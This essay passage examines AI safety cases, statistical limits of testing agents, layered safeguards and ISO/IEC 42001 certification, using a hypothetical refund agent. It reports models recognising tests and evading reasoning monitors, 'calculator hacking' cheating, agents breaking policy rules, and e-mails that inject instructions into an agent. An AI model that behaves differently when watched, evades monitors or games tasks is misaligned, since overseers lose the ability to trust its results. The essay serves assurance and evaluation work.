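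OpenAI's next document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, appeared on 18 November. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, and OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The company had already applied a check of this kind to Astra. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, mentions that OpenAI had to evaluate the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, before using it more widely inside the company. OpenAI also now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

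These are worthwhile precautions, and a safety case could cite several of them as evidence. But the November document describes how OpenAI handles its models in general. *Path to Astra* is closer in form to a safety case because it concerns a single model, compares it with a stated threshold, and describes the safeguards OpenAI thinks necessary as a result. To complete the argument, OpenAI would also have to state how much risk remains with those safeguards in place and justify accepting it.

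Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it assesses what its models could do, how that might lead to harm, and how much risk remains after its precautions. These reports are closer to safety cases than OpenAI's general documents are in one respect, because they reach a conclusion about the risk itself. Unlike a safety case, however, a risk report can conclude that the risk is too high and still serve its purpose. Anthropic's policy in 2025 had asked for something more like a safety case in certain circumstances. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison from that year, quotes the policy's requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

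In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that it understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. This matters to the rest of Anthropic's argument because, if models are improving faster than the company assumes, its tests go out of date sooner and its staff have less time to prepare safeguards for the next model. In a separate assessment that month, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

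The review is good evidence for having outsiders examine such documents, but it came about three months after the report. Anthropic also did not publish most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its separate assessment, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, so other readers have to rely on METR's account of much of it. That may be the best available arrangement when the evidence is dangerous to publish, but it relies heavily on one reviewer.

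Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent is the safety case review in its Frontier Safety Framework. The September 2025 version calls for this review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its capability thresholds, and the review must include an analysis showing that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level. *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes a provision that internal bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, review and approve the response once a model reaches an alert threshold. On paper, the framework requires a genuine safety case, because the review's conclusion is about the remaining risk of one model. An outsider would have to read the analyses to judge whether DeepMind meets this requirement.

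The retailer would learn little about refunds from these documents. Frontier developers concentrate on catastrophes, and a model that is nowhere near causing one can still pay $200 to anyone who words the request the right way. The retailer could reasonably get some idea of how the developer tests its models and how seriously it responds to bad results.

### Does the case come too late?

Some of the sharpest criticism of this work comes from supporters of safety cases. Feakins et al., who belong to York's safety research community, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but neglect much of the method. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. both justified safety cases for AI partly by their long use in dangerous industries. Feakins et al. argue that developers can't draw support from that history if they don't adopt the techniques those industries use.

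The main complaint about developers' safety cases is that they are started too late, after the most useful decisions have been made. A developer that identifies help with chemical or biological weapons as a hazard at the outset can train the model to be less capable of giving it. Managers can also consider whether to build some kinds of model at all, for example one that performs better but reasons in a form that people can't follow. A developer that starts the case with a finished model can only test it, add safeguards, or decline to release it.

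Feakins and colleagues also criticise developers for neglecting the hazard analysis that should come before the argument. They warn that without this analysis, the safety case may become what their field calls "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision already made.

Part of this criticism seems a little unfair to Buhl and colleagues. Their main example was deployment, but they also suggested safety cases for decisions such as whether to begin a training run, and their sketch includes a risk identification report as evidence. Clymer and colleagues likewise thought that developers could adapt their approach to decisions about continuing training. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge some of these remarks but reply that the researchers left the idea largely undeveloped.

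Events since then have mostly supported the York group. The models that reached Hugging Face did so during testing. In October 2026, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* reported that rapid progress had outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge during development.

OpenAI's extension of safety cases to training partly addresses the first complaint. If the company follows its guidelines, staff will write a case while they can still change the model. They will inspect the training data and repair training tasks that reward cheating, so their work on the case can affect what the model learns. The guidelines also require a pause when a new problem undermines the case, which keeps the case in use after its first approval.

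But reinforcement learning usually comes after pre-training, a long stage in which the model learns from an enormous quantity of text. A case that begins with reinforcement learning comes too late for decisions about what that text should include or the model's basic design. Feakins and colleagues would also object to a separate case for each stage. They criticise an earlier proposal by Hilton and others for a "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. To satisfy them, OpenAI would need one case that began with the first design decisions and continued until the model's retirement.

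The same dispute bears on certificates. Feakins and colleagues at York read Hilton and others as implying that arguments from a developer's organisation and training culture matter only for models of low capability. They suggest instead that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety may depend on the organisation around it. That seems plausible after a summer in which OpenAI's safety depended heavily on how quickly its staff noticed something odd. Their argument makes facts about management more relevant to a safety case, but it doesn't show that any particular certificate establishes those facts.

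Long (2026), a PhD student in the University of York's safety assurance community, responds differently to the York critique in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Long agrees that assurance should begin with development but doubts that anyone knows how to apply the traditional methods to highly capable AI. Engineers normally start by drawing a boundary between the system and its environment, then assure the system for a defined set of conditions. They also usually concentrate on harm from intended use and leave out deliberate attacks.

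All of this is manageable for a railway signal, but harder for a model that may find a way across the boundary or that works in conditions nobody listed. Even for the refund agent, a safety case that left out deliberate attacks would leave out fraudsters, who are the main reason to have one. So Feakins and colleagues may be right that developers should have used the older methods, but developers may still find that those methods don't cover the problems they most need help with.

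### Does writing a case distort judgement?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

Suppose, for example, that the retailer asks an engineer to write the refund agent's safety case in time for a launch on Friday. She knows it has to conclude that the agent is safe to launch. If nine tests go well and one fails, she will be tempted to find something unusual about the failed test. An engineer asked only to measure how often the agent pays the wrong person would have less reason to explain the failure away.

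Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has described a badly made safety case. In their tradition, engineers gather evidence about risk throughout development and the case brings it together, so nobody has to choose between gathering evidence and making a case. They regard the objection as a version of the old worry about paper safety. This is a fair account of what a safety case should be, but it answers the worry about motive less well, since engineers who collect evidence for years can still want the launch to go ahead. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that they work, although most practitioners believe they do.

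OpenAI's written dissent is a more practical answer, because it gives somebody the job of reaching the opposite conclusion. How well it works will depend on whether the dissenter is free to argue persuasively, given that everyone involved works for the same company. Removing the requirement to reach a fixed conclusion may not be enough either. Anthropic was free to describe the risk as it found it in its August report, and METR still thought the report understated an important part of that risk. The remedy in that case came from a reviewer outside the company.

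Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that even outside review would be enough. Westover criticizes a proposal under which a company would halt development until it convinced third-party auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control. Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would therefore fall back on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let the work continue. Westover thinks this would probably lead to "safetywashing", in which companies carry on as dangerously as before but with the auditors' approval.

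Westover also thinks that blocking dangerous deployments would not remove other dangers. A thief could steal an unreleased model, or the methods for making one, from the company that developed it. Safety cases that extended to training would help with this danger only if they also covered the company's security. Westover would rather use regulation to slow AI development now, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

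Westover argues that no convincing safety argument exists for the most capable models, and Buhl and colleagues concede much of this. They wrote in 2024 that researchers did not yet know how to assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. They also hold that a reviewer should presume a system unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. If Westover is right, a reviewer who applied that presumption would reject every case for those models, and the company would have to stop. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's own senior leaders would have to make that decision.

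## How much can testing prove about an agent?

Westover's doubts concern models that could cause a catastrophe. The retailer faces a smaller risk. The first subclaim in its safety case is that the refund agent issues unauthorised refunds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, so the engineers can calculate how many tests they would need to support it.

### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the agent issues an unauthorised refund in any one case. The chance that it passes a single test is then 1 − p. If the tests are independent of one another and representative of real cases, the chance that it passes all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want to know how large p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of a clean record:

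(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, the agent would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing every test.

With 100,000 cases a year and refunds of up to $200, the limits are:

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Unauthorised refunds a year at that limit | Maximum cost |
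|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | $200,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $20,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | $2,000 |

An agent that passes 3,000 tests may be flawless, but the tests can't rule out 100 unauthorised refunds a year, which is ten times what the retailer will accept. Showing that the agent meets the retailer's limit of 10 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. If the agent fails just one, the upper limit rises to about 16 refunds a year. Fixing the flaw would create a different system, so strictly speaking the engineers would have to start counting again.

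Testers can easily overstate n by counting repeated attempts at the same task as independent tests. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, gives an example from 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer-service agent. The agent never broke a rule against making more than one tool call per message. With n = 456, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.66%. But the runs consisted of four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task are likely to have the same result. Huang therefore counts the tasks, which gives a limit of 2.6%. If the retailer's testers wrote 750 e-mails and sent each one four times, they would have 3,000 results, but the cautious limit would be 400 unauthorised refunds a year rather than 100.

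### When the rule fails

The calculation assumes that real cases are drawn at random from the same pool as the tests, but fraudsters don't send e-mails at random. Suppose an unusual wording fools the agent but appears in none of the 30,000 tests. While nobody knows about it, the failure rate may be close to zero. Then somebody posts it online, 500 people copy it in a week, and the retailer loses up to $100,000. The test results were accurate for the e-mails people were sending before the post.

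Testers can and should look for such wordings deliberately. If they find none, they learn that people of a certain skill failed to break the agent in a certain time, which is useful but isn't a failure rate. Huang would count results from attack tests as evidence about attacks, and would want a further argument before applying them to ordinary use. Results from 30,000 polite e-mails about shoes that don't fit would likewise need a further argument before being applied to attacks.

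In a long task, an early mistake can also make the result wrong even if the agent does every later step correctly. The refund agent might read an e-mail, find the order, check the date, and send the money. If it picks the wrong order, it can still check that order's date correctly and pay the correct amount for it, so each later step would pass its own test. The engineers therefore can't test the steps separately and multiply the success rates, and they should count a case with ten steps as one test.

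*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of five ways in which agents break the assumptions of ordinary software testing. An agent may also respond differently to the same input on different days. Its goals, such as "escalate appropriately", are hard to write as exact requirements. It depends on outside services and people that a test can only imitate, and its behaviour may drift as its memory or the surrounding work changes. Of the 262 papers surveyed, 105 dealt mainly with how agents behave and only 14 with whether a result stays valid over time, though these counts don't measure the papers' quality. The retailer will therefore find much more advice on testing its agent this month than on how long to trust the result.

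### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. More tests don't help, because they give a more precise estimate of how often the model fails during testing, and the retailer wants to know how often it fails in deployment.

Recent models show signs of recognizing when they are being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reviews OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests of two models released that November. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was under evaluation than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. This makes recognition harder to study, because researchers often detect it by reading that reasoning.

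Mowshowitz thinks it is now safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are in a test, unless OpenAI changes course. That claim goes further than the finding, which was an increase in visible signs of test awareness. But the evidence could also understate the problem, since a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it, as Mowshowitz says GPT-6 Astra already did.

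Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It told readers to consider its clean results alongside the remaining failures, the signs that the model recognized the tests, and the limits of its monitoring.

The most likely problem in testing the refund agent is that the test e-mails look artificial. Testers invent customers with implausible names and orders numbered 0001 to 3000, and the model handles these e-mails more cautiously than it would handle real ones. The retailer can partly avoid this by testing the agent on real e-mails.

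### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI has tried on a large scale to forecast a model's misbehaviour before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. They had the new model write the next reply, and another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release, and later checked the forecast by grading real conversations in the same way.

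One study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in replayed conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

Across several releases in the GPT-5 series, the researchers looked at 13 comparisons in which the real rate of some kind of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts were right in seven, which is little better than chance, though 13 comparisons is a small sample.

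For one of those releases, GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the replays with a simple forecast that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The replays were closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but had no advantage overall. Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a forecast of no change. The replays were closer for eight of the 11 kinds whose rate changed substantially, and those are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

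Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for a form of cheating called "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. The retailer's limit is 10 per 100,000, so the agent would have passed easily on the forecast even though its real rate was more than three times the limit. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one, and estimate that with a perfect replay environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

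Such an environment is harder to build when the agent uses tools. If the refund agent checks an order during a replayed conversation, the test system has to supply the order as it stood on the day of the original conversation. OpenAI reports in the system card for GPT-6 Astra that it has since applied the method to agents, using internal traffic from its coding agent Codex to forecast the model's behaviour.

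The retailer could do the same, because it has years of customers' e-mails and knows which refunds were wrong. Whenever its supplier changes the model, it could replay those e-mails before letting the new version send money. OpenAI acknowledges that developers usually can't share such conversations with outside evaluators, because they are private. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat, a public collection of chats, gave weaker but still informative forecasts. Neither kind of replay includes frauds that haven't been tried yet, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as a complement to deliberate attacks and other tests.

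### Checking the path as well as the result

All of this assumes that testers can recognize a failure. Huang's October 2026 study suggests that they would miss many failures if they scored the refund agent in the obvious way, by checking whether the right customer received the right amount.

The 456 runs came from a public benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The agent was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, so its failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. Huang was mainly interested in what different checks would find in the same records, and added them one at a time:

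| Checks in use | Runs flagged by at least one check |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's own score, based on the outcome | 231 |
| Plus a check against 19 rules from the company's policy | 391 |
| Plus a check that the agent had grounds for what it did | 401 |
| Plus a monitor trained to predict failure early in a run | 407 |

In one run, the agent read that the contract for a telephone line had ended but restored the line anyway, against company policy. The benchmark scored this as a success because the agent then transferred the customer to a human colleague, which was the required outcome. The agent broke the same rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark passed 22 of those. In another run, the agent read twice that the customer had used only 8.7 of 15 gigabytes of data, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold them another gigabyte for $2. The agent broke no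 rules in that run, but it acted against facts it had just stated.

A flagged run isn't necessarily harmful. Some rules set the order in which the agent should try repairs, and a customer might never notice if it broke them. Huang also used simple substitutes for the more elaborate checking methods the study is meant to organise, so the counts don't measure how good those methods are. But they do show that a low rate of bad outcomes doesn't imply a low rate of broken rules. A retailer that tested only for wrong refunds could miss that its agent regularly skips the identity check, because the customers so far happened to be who they said they were.

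The 49 runs that no check flagged may also contain failures, because every check is limited by the information it receives. If two runs have identical logs but a contract had ended in only one of them, no program that reads only the log can judge both correctly.

Huang's remedy is a ledger that lists each requirement, the system it applies to, and the strength of evidence it needs. A requirement is "established" if the evidence is strong enough, "addressed" if some available method could check it, and "unaddressed" if none could. Seven of the 20 rules in the study were established, but only for those 456 runs. The rule about ended contracts was not established because the agent broke it 30 times.

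Huang then considered a gate, software that refuses any call to restore a line after the agent has seen that the line's contract has ended. Applied to the recordings, the gate rejected all 30 calls. If every such call goes through the gate and the gate keeps the relevant record, the rule is proven for every run without counting tests. The retailer's payment software likewise refuses refunds of more than $200. But a gate can only forbid actions. It can't make an agent answer a customer who deserves a refund. The recordings also couldn't show what the agent would have done after a refusal.

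### Why safeguards don't simply multiply

The retailer may decide that a second safeguard is cheaper than tens of thousands more tests. Suppose a filter misses 1% of hostile e-mails, and another model that reviews each proposed refund also misses 1%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.01%, or one hostile e-mail in 10,000.

Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the checks fail independently. The e-mails that get past the filter are probably the cleverest ones, and they may be hard for the reviewing model to catch too. If the filter misses 100 of 10,000 hostile e-mails and the reviewing model misses a fifth of those, 20 get through. The joint miss rate is then 0.2%, which is 20 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying two miss rates of 1%. The reviewing model could still have an overall miss rate of 1% if it missed 80 of the other 9,900 e-mails, so testing the two checks separately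 would not reveal the problem. In the worst case, both miss the same 100 e-mails and the second check adds nothing.

The chance that both checks miss a hostile e-mail is the filter's miss rate multiplied by the reviewing model's miss rate on the e-mails that get past the filter. To measure that second rate, the engineers have to collect such e-mails and test the reviewing model on them. This is slow, because a filter that misses 1% lets through only 100 of every 10,000 hostile e-mails they write.

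Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, use the same kind of conditional probability for agents whose safety depends on several layers. In their example of a care robot, one layer checks that a plan is permitted, another that the robot is in a situation it is cleared for, and a third that it moves safely. All three must work. If each works with 99% probability, the chance that at least one fails is at most 3%, however their failures are related, so 97% is a conservative figure to use in a safety case for the chance that all three work. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating such probabilities from an agent's records, in which one event depends on another, as an open problem.

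In Huang's telephone runs, the early-warning monitor and the benchmark's score flagged 161 runs in common, while independent checks with the same flag rates would have had about 93 in common. They overlapped more because Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's scores. The monitor caught none of the 30 breaches of the ended-contract rule, which the benchmark didn't look for either. Agreement between these two checks is therefore little more evidence than the result of one alone.

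OpenAI describes its combination of containment, monitoring and blocking as "defense in depth". How much protection the layers provide together depends on how differently they fail. For the refund agent, two language models that read the same e-mail provide weak protection, especially if they come from the same supplier. Pairing a model with payment software that requires a matching order is much better, because the wording of an e-mail can't affect whether the software finds an order.

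### Confidence in the whole argument

The 3/n rule applies to one subclaim, but the retailer's manager has to decide about the whole case. Some researchers would give every claim a probability and combine them. The conclusion can then be much less certain than any of the claims supporting it. Suppose the engineers are 95% sure of each of the four subclaims, and 95% sure that the four cover every serious harm. If these five judgements are independent, the engineers can be about 77% sure of the top claim. If they don't know how the judgements are related, they can conclude only that the figure is at least 75%.

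The 95% in the rule of three describes how a testing procedure performs over many repetitions. It becomes a degree of belief only with further assumptions, including that the tests were fair. The 95% for the claim that nobody has forgotten a hazard is somebody's opinion. Combining the two produces a number that looks more scientific than the numbers behind it. It can also penalise candour, because an author who writes down five more assumptions, each a little doubtful, gets a lower score than one who leaves them out. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied numerical methods to an argument about cyberattacks and found confidence hard to quantify, although the attempt helped to improve the argument.

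*Assurance 2.0* puts more weight on searching for defeaters until no remaining doubt would change the decision. This suits the refund agent, because an engineer can learn what to do next from "the testers' e-mails were too polite" but not from "77%". But the search has no natural end, and its success depends on who is searching. A team can answer 40 trivial objections and never think of the stolen e-mail account. Counting the answered defeaters would be no better than inventing a probability, since a single unanswered one may be enough to invalidate the case.

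The retailer would do best to use numbers for what it has counted, and defeaters to challenge the assumptions behind the count. A manager could then see that 30,000 tests support the limit for ordinary e-mails, that no test supports it for new frauds, and that a daily cap on payments restricts losses from them.

### Language models as reviewers

Finding defeaters takes time, and safety cases can be long. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMs as Judges* that one for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. They tested whether language models could do some of the reviewing.

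The researchers collected published, human-written GSN assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing, and converted the diagrams into structured text. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash apply the GSN standard's stages of review to each case and score it from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). They tried three kinds of instruction: a plain request, a request with steps to follow, and the same steps with a worked example. They then judged whether the reviews were coherent, useful and informative.

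DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, and most of the models were reasonably good reviewers. But they also invented problems and made comments too general to be much use to an author. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the results.

Models have improved a lot since then, so current ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they would still need access to the test e-mails and the fraud records to judge whether the tests were realistic. The retailer should also avoid using the same model to run the refund agent, write the hostile e-mails and review the safety case, because a model that missed a trick when writing the e-mails would probably miss it again when reviewing the case.

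## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establish, and how does it differ from a safety case?

The refund agent's tests and defeaters all bear on the managers' claim that the agent is safe enough for its job. Their other claim was that the company manages AI by an audited process, and to back that up they could seek a certificate to ISO/IEC 42001. The standard is short. Its requirements fill about a dozen pages, followed by a list of precautions and some 25 pages of advice on carrying them out. The text is the same in India and Europe: the Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) is identical to the international version, and CEN, a European standards body, approved it without modification in March 2026. (It is a different document from prEN 18286, a European quality-management standard connected with the EU's AI Act.)

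### What the clauses require

The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. Clause 4, on context, requires the retailer to determine what its AI systems are for, what role it plays in them, and whose needs it will take into account. The retailer must then document the scope of its management system, which may cover only part of the company. If the scope were limited to customer service, the certificate would not cover the AI that sets the retailer's prices.

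Clause 5, on leadership, requires senior managers to adopt an AI policy, provide the resources to carry it out, and assign someone to report to them on how the management system performs. Clause 7, on support, covers staff competence, awareness, communication and records.

Clauses 6 and 8 contain most of what is specific to AI. Clause 6, on planning, requires the retailer to design methods for assessing risks and impacts, and to set objectives, which should be measurable "if practicable". Clause 8, on operation, requires it to use those methods at planned intervals and when it proposes a significant change. It must also keep control of relevant products and services that it buys, which would include its supplier's model.

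Clause 9, on evaluation, requires the retailer to decide what to measure, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. Clause 10, on improvement, covers what happens after a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. Suppose the retailer's own rules require every refund to match a purchase, and a fraudster's e-mail gets the agent to issue a refund without one. The retailer has to correct the error, deal with the consequences, find the cause, and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. If the cause was that nobody had realized an e-mail could contain instructions the agent would follow, staff should also check the company's other AI systems that read text from strangers, such as one that processes suppliers' invoices. A safety case for the refund agent alone would give staff no reason to check those other systems.

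### Risks, impacts and controls

The risk assessment must cover consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, and their likelihood where applicable. The retailer compares the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk and decides which risks to treat first. For each of those, it chooses controls, which are measures that change or maintain a risk. The $200 ceiling in the payment software is a control, as is a rule that a clerk must approve larger refunds.

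The retailer then compares its controls with the 38 in Annex A, which fall into nine groups, to check that it hasn't left out any necessary ones.

| Group | Controls | What one of them might mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | A written policy on the use of AI |
| Internal organisation | 2 | A way for staff to report concerns about the agent |
| Resources | 5 | A record of the tools, data and people the agent depends on |
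| Impact assessment | 4 | A written assessment of how the agent could affect customers |
| System life cycle | 9 | Documented tests, with criteria for using them |
| Data | 5 | Quality requirements for the order records the agent reads |
| Information for others | 4 | A way for customers to report harm |
| Use | 3 | A check that staff use the agent only as intended |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | An agreed division of responsibilities with the model's supplier |

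None of the 38 controls is compulsory. The retailer records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what it has included and excluded. The retailer might include event logs because staff need them to work out how a wrong refund happened, and exclude the control on preparing training data because it trains no models. A manager then has to approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

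Most of the controls require the organisation to define, document or establish something without specifying its content. The testing control, for example, requires it to "define and document verification and validation measures". Either a plan to send the agent 300 polite e-mails or a plan to send it 30,000, many of them hostile, would be a documented measure. Annex B has better advice, including that testers should consider whether their data represent the intended use and what error rate is acceptable. The retailer must consider this advice when it implements a control, but doesn't have to justify departing from it.

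The impact assessment is separate from the risk assessment, though its results feed into it. It covers what the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies. A $200 refund to a fraudster is mainly the retailer's loss, but a wrongful refusal harms the customer and costs the retailer nothing at first, so a risk assessment that considered only the company's money would miss that harm.

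Two other standards give guidance on these assessments. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers the people a system affects, its benefits and harms, and its failures and foreseeable misuse. It also has a heading for the geographical area and languages of the deployment, which should prompt the retailer to consider its customers who write poor English. ISO/IEC 23894 covers AI risk management, including how an organisation might decide how much risk to take. Neither standard makes that decision a requirement.

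### Who sets the acceptable risk?

The standard requires the organisation to set criteria for "distinguishing acceptable from non-acceptable risks" but specifies no figures. The retailer accepts unauthorised refunds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, or fewer than ten a year. A competitor with an identical agent might accept 1 in 100, which would allow 1,000 a year at a cost of up to $200,000. Both companies can hold the same certificate if they follow their own procedures.

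ISO/IEC 42001 requires the AI policy to suit the organisation's purpose and include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, such as laws. "Designated management" must approve the residual risk, but those managers don't have to be independent of the team that wants to launch. For example, the sales director could accept the risk of an agent that the sales department had asked for.

ISO/IEC 42001 could hardly set a single acceptable error rate, because it applies to organisations of every size and type, and no one rate could suit both an AI agent that handles refunds and a system that reads X-rays. But a customer who sees the certificate learns only that the company has set its own limits on risk, and would have to ask for its risk criteria to find out what those limits are.

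The retailer also sets the "planned intervals" between assessments and decides which changes count as significant. Replacing the model should surely count, but if the supplier updates the model without notice, the retailer may not know there is a change to assess.

### From application to renewal

ISO/IEC 17021-1 (ISO, 2015) sets out the general procedure for certifying a management system, from application to renewal. The retailer applies with a proposed scope, and the certification body checks whether it has the competence, time and independence to do the audit. If it declines the application, it must record its reasons and tell the retailer, according to the accreditation body IAS (2021).

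The certification body then decides how long the audit should take under ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI audits to the general audit requirements. The final draft of that standard (ISO, 2025) linked audit time to the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and allowed adjustments for other factors. Headcount is an odd starting point for timing an agent's audit, since two engineers can run an agent that handles 100,000 cases a year.

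Before the audit, the certification body also has to ask whether the retailer will withhold any confidential material, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material, the audit can't go ahead until the two sides agree on access.

The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors mainly read the documents and judge whether the retailer is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to check whether people do what the documents describe. They might ask to see the refund agent's risk assessment, the manager's approval, the test report the assessment relies on, and the minutes of the meeting where senior managers discussed it.

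A certificate by itself doesn't show that an auditor ever looked at a particular agent, because auditors only examine a sample of systems. Suppose the retailer runs 40 AI systems and the auditors pick five at random for close inspection. The chance that they pick the refund agent is 1 in 8. If they also pick five at random on each of the next two annual visits, the chance that they inspect it at least once is about 33%. The real odds should be better, since sensible auditors would start with the systems that can spend money.

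The auditors report a nonconformity if they find that the retailer has not met a requirement. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results, and the certification body must verify the correction before it issues a certificate. A minor one requires only an acceptable plan for correcting it. Failing to assess an agent's risks might be a major nonconformity, while a single missing signature would probably be minor.

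Readers should check the certificate's stated scope, since it may cover only some of a company's services, as AWS's does. An AI certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and include a statement that the certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The retailer therefore can't use it to put a mark of approval on the refund agent. A mark would need a separate product certification scheme, which could draw on the management-system certificate to avoid repeating tests.

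The certificate lasts three years from the certification decision. IAS describes surveillance audits in the first and second years and a recertification audit in the third. The certification body can also carry out special audits, and can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or reduce its scope. If the retailer changes its model a month after a surveillance audit, the standard relies on the retailer to reassess the agent, and the auditors may not see the new assessment for another 11 months.

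### Rules for the auditors

ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements intended to ensure that AI auditors have some knowledge of AI. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI systems, and 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems. Each also needs previous experience auditing some kind of management system. Together, the members of an audit team must know all the Annex A controls and be able to trace a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

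The lead auditor would normally need experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had that when the rules came out in July 2025, so for up to two years after the year of publication, three audits of information-security management count instead. Some of today's lead auditors may therefore know much more about information security than about language models. The competence requirements also don't include attacking a system to find out whether it fails, so an auditor could be fully qualified without ever having done so.

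To protect its independence, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not carry out their internal audits, even under another name such as "assessments", or outsource the certification audit. It must have insurance or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' revenue, to cover damage from breaches of organisational duties that involve non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001. The requirement doesn't extend to product liability.

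Accreditation bodies check that certification bodies follow these rules. India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses a clause-by-clause form called the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). It requires a certification body to show which of its procedures meets each rule, including a general one against implying that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant. NABCB's assessors are three steps away from the refund agent, since they check the certification body, which checks the retailer, which checks the agent.

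### What the standard offers for agents

ISO/IEC 42001 does not mention AI agents, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) identifies one provision that is relevant to them. It states that "degree of autonomy" is a factor in the risk assessment under clause 6.1.2, so a certified organisation must at least have recorded that its system takes actions.

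That phrase does not appear in clause 6.1.2 or anywhere else in the standard. The closest wording is "level of automation", which occurs only in the annexes. Annex B suggests it as one possible factor in deciding when to carry out an impact assessment. Annex C lists it as a possible source of risk and adds only that it can affect concerns such as safety, fairness or security. Because Annex B only suggests considering it and Annex C is purely informative, an organisation could meet the standard without recording how much its system does unsupervised.

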